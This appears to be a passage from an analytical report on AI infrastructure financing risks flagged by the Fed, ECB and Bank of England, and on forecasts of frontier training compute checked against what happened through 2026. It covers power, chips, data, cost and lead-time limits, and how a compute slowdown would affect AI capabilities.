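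The Fed also points out that chipmakers have guaranteed the future value of used chips, so they could lose much more in a downturn than the debts on their balance sheets suggest. According to Yicai's summary, the Fed says the pace of investment may soon exceed that of the 1990s telecom boom. It adds that hyperscalers' strong cash flow had limited their need to borrow, at least until 2026.

The Fed surveyed 23 contacts at banks, funds and advisory firms in September and October, and 87% named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50% in May. Some were worried about cyberattacks or high share prices, so the increase does not only reflect concern about debt.

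The ECB compares AI financing with the credit boom before 2008. It fears that if earnings disappoint, the debt other companies have raised against hyperscalers' promises would gradually move onto the hyperscalers' balance sheets, raising their measured debt and lowering their ratings. Lichtenberg likens this to December 2007, when Citigroup moved $49 billion of assets from off-balance-sheet vehicles onto its own books. Those vehicles had to keep renewing short-term debt, so they failed within months once lenders lost confidence. Most AI leases and project bonds last for years, which gives companies more time to adjust.

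The European Central Bank's second fear is that circular deals make demand look stronger than it is. Its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) concludes that these deals make underlying demand "hard to gauge". It also concludes that euro area banks have no material direct exposure to a fall in AI assets but could suffer through their links with other lenders.

The ECB also simulated a severe shock to global private credit, meaning loans that funds make directly to companies. Direct losses to euro area institutions would be "limited", but insurers and pension funds would lose more as the prices of leveraged loans, high-yield bonds and shares fell, according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*. The test is about whether Europe's financial system would survive, and a shock that European insurers survived could still make it impossible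 for a data centre developer in Texas to borrow.

All three central banks published totals for what companies have promised to pay, but the totals measure different things. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) explains which companies the Bank of England included.

| Central bank | Total | Companies | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Over $3 trillion | Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle | Leases not yet begun, purchase contracts and guarantees |
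| ECB | Over $4 trillion | The same seven and Anthropic | Commitments off the balance sheet |
| Bank of England | Just over $4 trillion | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, SpaceX | Existing debt and commitments off the balance sheet |

Anthropic's roughly $900 billion of commitments could explain most of the difference between the first two totals. If so, the ECB's figure counts some of the same computing twice. None of these totals is an estimate of losses, and the Fed warns that its total is not directly comparable with debt, because it adds up payments due over many years without discounting the later ones.

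### The case that the market can absorb the debt

Brill's argument compares debt with earnings. Hyperscalers' debt has grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while their yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation have grown by $323 billion. On that measure, little more than a year of the extra earnings would repay the extra debt. Interest is also small compared with cash flow. Dina reports that the five companies paid a combined $10 billion of interest in 2025, and their operations brought in more than 50 times as much cash in the first nine months of 2026.

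Comparing debt with earnings makes the debt look easier to repay than it is, because the earnings are counted before depreciation. A company that has to replace its chips every five or six years cannot use all of its earnings to repay debt. The comparison also leaves out the leases and purchase contracts that worry central banks. Even so, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have small enough debts that a default by any of them in the next few years looks very unlikely.

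Brill expects their combined free cash flow to fall to about minus $200 billion in 2027 and to turn positive by 2029, so they would need to borrow less from 2028. This forecast assumes that capital spending grows more slowly. Analysts' average forecasts, compiled by Vanguard, show the same pattern for the five companies.

| Year | Forecast capital spending | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $777 billion | +87% |
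| 2027 | $1,080 billion | +39% |
| 2028 | $1,190 billion | +10% |
| 2029 | $1,150 billion | −3% |

The debt therefore looks manageable partly because analysts expect spending to stop growing. If spending grew by another 39% in 2028, it would reach about $1.5 trillion, which is $310 billion more than forecast. The hyperscalers are expected to raise about that much from AI-related bonds in 2026. Investors might well lend the extra money, but Brill's forecast is not evidence that they would.

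Those making this case often have money at stake. Invesco's portfolios may hold the companies' bonds, and Apollo, which publicises Europe's appetite for AI debt, earns money by arranging and buying it. But Brill says Invesco is keeping cash in reserve because it expects competition for capital to lower the bonds' prices. Lower prices mean higher yields, so even an investor who believes in the borrowers expects their borrowing costs to rise.

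### What credit prices miss

Public bond prices cover only part of the debt. The Fed estimates that public debt tied to advanced computing exceeds $1.1 trillion, but says private deals make the full amount hard to measure. A private loan has no daily market price, and the lender usually estimates its value from time to time, so bad news about a project can take months to show up in that estimate.

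Averages can also hide problems in one part of the market. Investment-grade spreads cover banks, drug companies and many other borrowers, so a low average is little help in judging the risk of lending to a former cryptocurrency miner building its first data centre. Credit analysts have begun to separate AI-linked debt from other debt, according to The Information's *AI Data Center Debt Is Showing Up Everywhere*.

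Guarantees also distort prices, since the yield on Anthropic's senior chip debt mostly reflects confidence in Broadcom. If chipmakers and hyperscalers became unwilling to give more guarantees, new projects would have to pay closer to the 8.5% on the unsupported part of that debt, even if the prices of existing bonds had not changed.

The money available to weaker borrowers may already be shrinking. Business development companies, funds that lend mainly to smaller businesses, hold some of the riskier data centre debt. The Fed found that the funds' prices had fallen, that investors were taking out more money than they put in, and that funds were still limiting withdrawals. A fund in that position has little to lend to a new data centre, even if the developer offers a high yield.

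## Forecasts of training growth, checked against what happened

In August 2024 Epoch AI forecast that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, would be feasible by 2030. Since then, the supply of power, chips and money has grown at least as fast as Epoch AI expected. But developers have spread these resources over many uses, and no publicly known training run has used more compute than Grok 4's, which set the record in July 2025.

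### Extending a trend and looking for the first shortage

Training compute grows mainly because developers use more chips, faster chips and longer runs, and these growth rates multiply. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the number of chips in leading clusters and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year, so the clusters' performance rose about 2.6-fold a year. Training runs also became about 1.4 times as long each year, according to Epoch AI. Together these trends give 3.6-fold annual growth, close to the fourfold growth in training compute that Epoch AI measured in 2024.

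A forecaster extends the trend, then asks which input would run out first. The largest runs in August 2024 had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and six more years of fourfold growth gives

5 × 10²⁵ × 4⁶ ≈ 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Epoch AI then estimated how large a run each input would allow by 2030.

| Input | Expected supply | Largest possible run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
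| Power across linked US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Bandwidth between linked sites | 4 to 20 petabits per second | 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delay inside the cluster | — | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The last limit exists because a model's layers must run one after another, so each batch takes a minimum time however many chips the developer adds.

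Epoch AI expected power to run short first. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need 5,000 times the compute used to train Meta's Llama 3.1, which drew 27 megawatts. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. With those changes, power would have to rise only about 200-fold, to roughly 6 gigawatts.

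A 5-gigawatt campus could barely support such a run if it trained for more than 300 days. The forecast was easier to meet with linked sites. Epoch AI projected that US data centres would have 30 gigawatts for AI by 2030, and that the best-supplied company would have a third of it and use 80% of that for training, or 8 gigawatts for one run.

### The forecast after two years

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 was trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly three times the trend line at its release. By December 2026 the trend line had reached about 1.3 × 10²⁷. No known run is that large, but this is only weak evidence of a slowdown, because developers now rarely publish these figures. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI computing on LessWrong, estimates that the largest models of 2026 used 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which matches the trend. The estimate assumes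 that developers ran 300 megawatts of chips for three months at 40% of peak speed, so it shows only what they could have done.

The forecast for power was too low. It implied about 9.5 gigawatts of AI data centres in North America at the end of 2026. The sites Epoch AI now tracks worldwide have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, and Epoch AI estimates that its list covered only 44% of the world's AI computing in September. The forecast also implied that the company with the most power would have about 10 gigawatts in 2030. OpenAI expects to pass that in 2027. Epoch AI had deliberately assumed that supply would grow no faster than utilities and analysts predicted. This assumption left out most of the power plants that developers have since ordered for their own land.

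The computing capacity of new AI chips has grown within the range Epoch AI expected. It thought AI chip production would grow by 30% to 100% a year and chips would become 44% faster each year, so new capacity would grow between 1.9-fold and 2.9-fold a year. Epoch AI reports that the actual rate since 2024 has been about 2.5-fold. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Analysts had expected Nvidia to ship at most that many H100s in all of 2024.

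Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, roughly 13 million of them that year. If yearly sales keep growing 2.5-fold, the total will pass 50 million by the end of 2026 and 130 million a year later, more than the 100 million that AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted in 2025 for December 2027. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100 equivalents.

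Epoch AI did not forecast whether companies would pay for such runs, but it cited reports of a single $100 billion project planned for 2028 as a sign that they might. The five largest buyers together spent more than $500 billion in the first nine months of 2026, though across many sites and not only on AI.

Epoch AI's forecast assumed that one training run would use 26% of all AI capacity, which looks too high. OpenAI used about 11% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and only about half of its computing that year went to research and training. In 2024, most of its research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. If that was still true in 2025, OpenAI's final runs used less than 3% of the world total, averaged over the year. A developer can put a much larger share into one run for a few months, but that delays its experiments or its service to customers.

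The limit from data is still uncertain, and it may be tighter than Epoch AI thought. Epoch AI assumed 20 training tokens per parameter, while Nesov calculates that a mixture-of-experts model using one in 30 of its parameters would ideally have 240 tokens for each active one. A run on D tokens, with r tokens per active parameter, takes

6 × (D / r) × D = 6D² / r FLOP.

At 240 tokens per parameter, a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use about 2,800 trillion tokens. Nesov assumes that only 200 trillion different tokens are available. Developers could still complete the run by repeating the data several times, generating synthetic data or training a larger model on fewer tokens than is ideal, but the model might be weaker than one trained with the same compute and enough different tokens.

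Bandwidth within a region has already reached the forecast range, since Meta designed Prometheus for 16 to 48 petabits per second. No company has published such figures for links between distant regions. The limit set by delay inside the cluster remains untested, because even a run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP is less than 1/2,000 of the lowest estimate of that limit.

Later forecasts also show growth continuing until 2030, but they differ on how much. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, projects that the largest models will use 1,000 times as much compute as the largest at the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, gives a 125-fold increase without hard limits in energy, chips or data. Measured from Grok 4, these increases imply 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is above the 2024 forecast, and 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is below it.

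### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

A developer's computing can grow faster than the world's as long as other users still have chips it can buy or rent. The table shows how much computing the five largest frontier developers used in December 2025, as estimated in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The shares assume that the chips operating worldwide were equivalent to 16 million H100s.

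| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |
| **Total** | **6.13 million** | | **38%** |

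The estimate of 16 million chips running worldwide assumes that buyers take three months to install them. If installation takes six months, only about 12 million were running, and the five developers used just over half of them. The world's other chips are used to select which posts and advertisements to show people, run open-weight models, generate images and video, and do scientific work.

The time a developer can grow this way is

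years = ln(final share / starting share) / ln(its growth / world growth).

In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's computing. If their computing quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share reaches 80% in 4.8 years. At the same growth rates, all five developers go from 38% to 80% in 2.6 years. If the world's computing grows only 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, the five reach 80% in 1.6 years, around the middle of 2027.

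Once the developers have nearly all the chips, their computing power can grow only as fast as the world's total. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining fourfold growth would then require world spending on AI computing to more than double every year, even with better chips. If spending started at $1 trillion in 2027 and only doubled each year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, around 7% of the world's present economic output.

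Developers can also devote more of their computing to the final run, or train for longer, but both have limits too. Epoch AI thinks runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because better chips and methods arrive in the meantime. It expects developers to reach that length around 2027. Epoch AI now estimates that training compute is growing fivefold a year. If that is right and runs stop getting longer, growth would fall to about 3.6-fold a year unless developers added chips faster.

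### Longer waits and larger bills

One argument for a slowdown is that larger projects take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from September 2025, estimates the delay between planning a project and using it. A developer could rent a few thousand GPUs almost immediately and buy tens of thousands in about half a year. A very large data centre with its own power plant takes two or three years. Projects worth about $300 billion would need new chip factories, which take four or five years.

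The essay's best guess is that every tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to a project's length. Longer projects also slow investment decisions, because investors prefer to see what one stage earns before they pay for the next. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing in 2025, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. Extending that trend gives a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, which Epoch AI adjusts to about 2035.

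A year later, this slowdown has not appeared in the largest developers' spending. OpenAI expected its computing bill to triple in 2026, and Anthropic's has been growing fourfold a year. Developers have also committed to large purchases without waiting for the revenue from earlier ones. The argument may still prove right, because developers have not yet reached the stage that needs many new chip factories. Epoch AI concedes that political pressure or automated construction could shorten the delays, and that the effect of the delays might be only half as large.

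New capacity worldwide grew fastest in 2023, about sixfold, and has grown 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect the wait for Nvidia's next chips.

Revenue is a more basic limit. In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Nesov calculated that the computing power of the largest training systems was growing 3.55-fold a year. Computing power per dollar grew 1.4-fold a year, and higher spending accounted for the rest. One of these systems cost $4 to $5 billion in 2024 and would cost $22 to $28 billion in 2026. If the trend continued, the cost would reach $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which Nesov thought companies could not pay without a transformative commercial success.

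At the ratio of revenue to cost in the earlier one-gigawatt example, a $140 billion system would need about $36 billion in annual revenue to break even, and a $770 billion system would need about $196 billion. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the company could plausibly support the $140 billion system, especially as the same chips can serve customers between training runs. The $770 billion system would need almost three times that revenue.

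Replies to Nesov disputed the size and timing of the slowdown. One commenter estimated growth from the supply side: if chip production rises 1.3-fold a year and chip performance 1.2-fold, the total is about 1.56-fold a year instead of 1.4-fold. Another noted that Nvidia's profit margins could shrink, which would make data centres 30% to 60% cheaper. Nesov answered that even a 60% saving would come only once and would be worth less than three years of growth at 1.4-fold. The commenter who raised Nvidia's margins also expected AI progress to slow visibly only two or three years after growth in computing did, because developers would still be learning to use the computing power they had.

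Nesov's 2026 estimates put most of the slowdown after 2029.

| Year of model | IT power used for pre-training | Compute | Growth from previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 GW | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | — |
| 2027 | 1 GW | 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 4.6-fold |
| 2028 | 3 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 3.3-fold |
| 2029 | 5 GW | 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 4-fold |
| 2030 | 7 GW | 10²⁹ FLOP | 1.3-fold |
| 2031 | 11 GW | 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 2.2-fold |

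On this path, developers would reach Epoch AI's 2030 target a year late. No campus on Epoch AI's current list is due to have 3 gigawatts by 2028, so developers would need to link sites by then unless they soon start a larger campus. An older forum post, *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, predicted a slowdown partly because it assumed that developers could not train efficiently across sites. A commenter pointed out that Google had already trained Gemini in several data centres.

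### If spending stopped growing

Training compute would keep rising for years even if spending stopped growing, because chips would still improve and developers would still have their older ones. Suppose a developer has doubled its spending on chips every year, and each dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing as the year before, so the computing it buys has grown 2.6-fold a year. After year 0, its spending stays level. It uses each chip for five years, and the table counts the computing it bought in year 0 as 1.

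| Year | New computing bought | Total computing in use | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.61 | 2.6-fold |
| 1 | 1.30 | 2.89 | 1.8-fold |
| 2 | 1.69 | 4.52 | 1.6-fold |
| 3 | 2.20 | 6.57 | 1.5-fold |
| 4 | 2.86 | 9.04 | 1.4-fold |
| 5 | 3.71 | 11.76 | 1.3-fold |

If the developer always trains on the same share of its chips for the same length of time, its training compute rises 7.3-fold in five years, compared with 119-fold if spending had kept doubling. From the fifth year, training compute grows at the same rate as chips improve.

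The 7.3-fold increase depends on one run using both old and new chips, which will often be at different sites. A developer that trains only on the chips it bought that year gets a 3.7-fold increase. Linking sites would therefore be more useful after a slowdown, and methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google tested on two generations of TPUs, would help combine old and new chips.

A tenfold increase in training compute takes almost nine years at 1.3-fold annual growth, compared with less than two at fourfold. If training compute reached 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 and then grew 1.3-fold a year, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would come in about 2037. With Nesov's 1.4-fold growth, it would come in about 2035.

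### What slower growth would do to capabilities

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much a slowdown in computing would delay AI progress. They measured progress by time horizon, a metric from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. An agent's time horizon is how long a human takes to do software tasks that the agent completes with 50% success. Time horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

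In their model, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the quality of the algorithms A:

Y = F(A × C)

Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need computing, E. Ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve, so the growth of A settles at a fixed multiple of the growth of E:

growth of A = (λ / β) × growth of E

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β how quickly ideas become harder to find. If training and experiments keep the same shares of total computing, then

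growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ / β) × growth of total computing,

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when A × C rises by 1%. If γ is constant, halving the growth of computing also halves the growth of the time horizon.

The team tested whether γ is constant on models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members differ in size but use the same algorithms. A single value of γ fitted well across about four orders of magnitude of compute. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, but less so after the team corrected for how much data each model had.

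OpenAI's spending projection implied that its computing would grow more slowly from about 2028. Under that projection, AI would complete half of month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. The delay in reaching 80% would be seven years rather than four, because AI starts further from that goal and more of the progress has to happen after growth in computing slows.

Flat spending would have a larger effect. OpenAI's computing and the time horizon of its models grew at nearly the same rate, so under this model both should double in about the same time. If flat spending slowed computing growth to between 1.3-fold and 1.4-fold a year, the time horizon's doubling time would lengthen from seven months to between 25 and 32 months.

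These delays depend on the assumption that computing power, rather than researchers' labour, limits progress in algorithms. That assumption could fail if AI systems that do research find more improvements with the same chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was recently doubling about every month. This shows how quickly AI labour is entering research, but it doesn't measure how much the agents discover.

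If training growth slowed, cheaper models would soften the effect on users. The cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Existing abilities could therefore keep spreading even if training stalled. The savings could also free chips for training, but only if demand did not use them up. According to *AI scaling*, Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply.

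Forecasts of AI progress have often been too low. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored past forecasts and found that most people had underestimated progress. A January 2026 forecast of time horizons already looked too low by early March, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 points too low.

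Revenue matters more than benchmark scores for training compute. In its 2025 report on AI in 2030, Epoch AI projected forward a trend in which AI developers' revenue tripled every year. In May 2026, it reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had more than tripled in the first three months of that year, from $9 billion to $30 billion. Higher revenue lets developers keep paying for larger systems for longer, but it doesn't speed up the construction of a chip factory, which takes four years.
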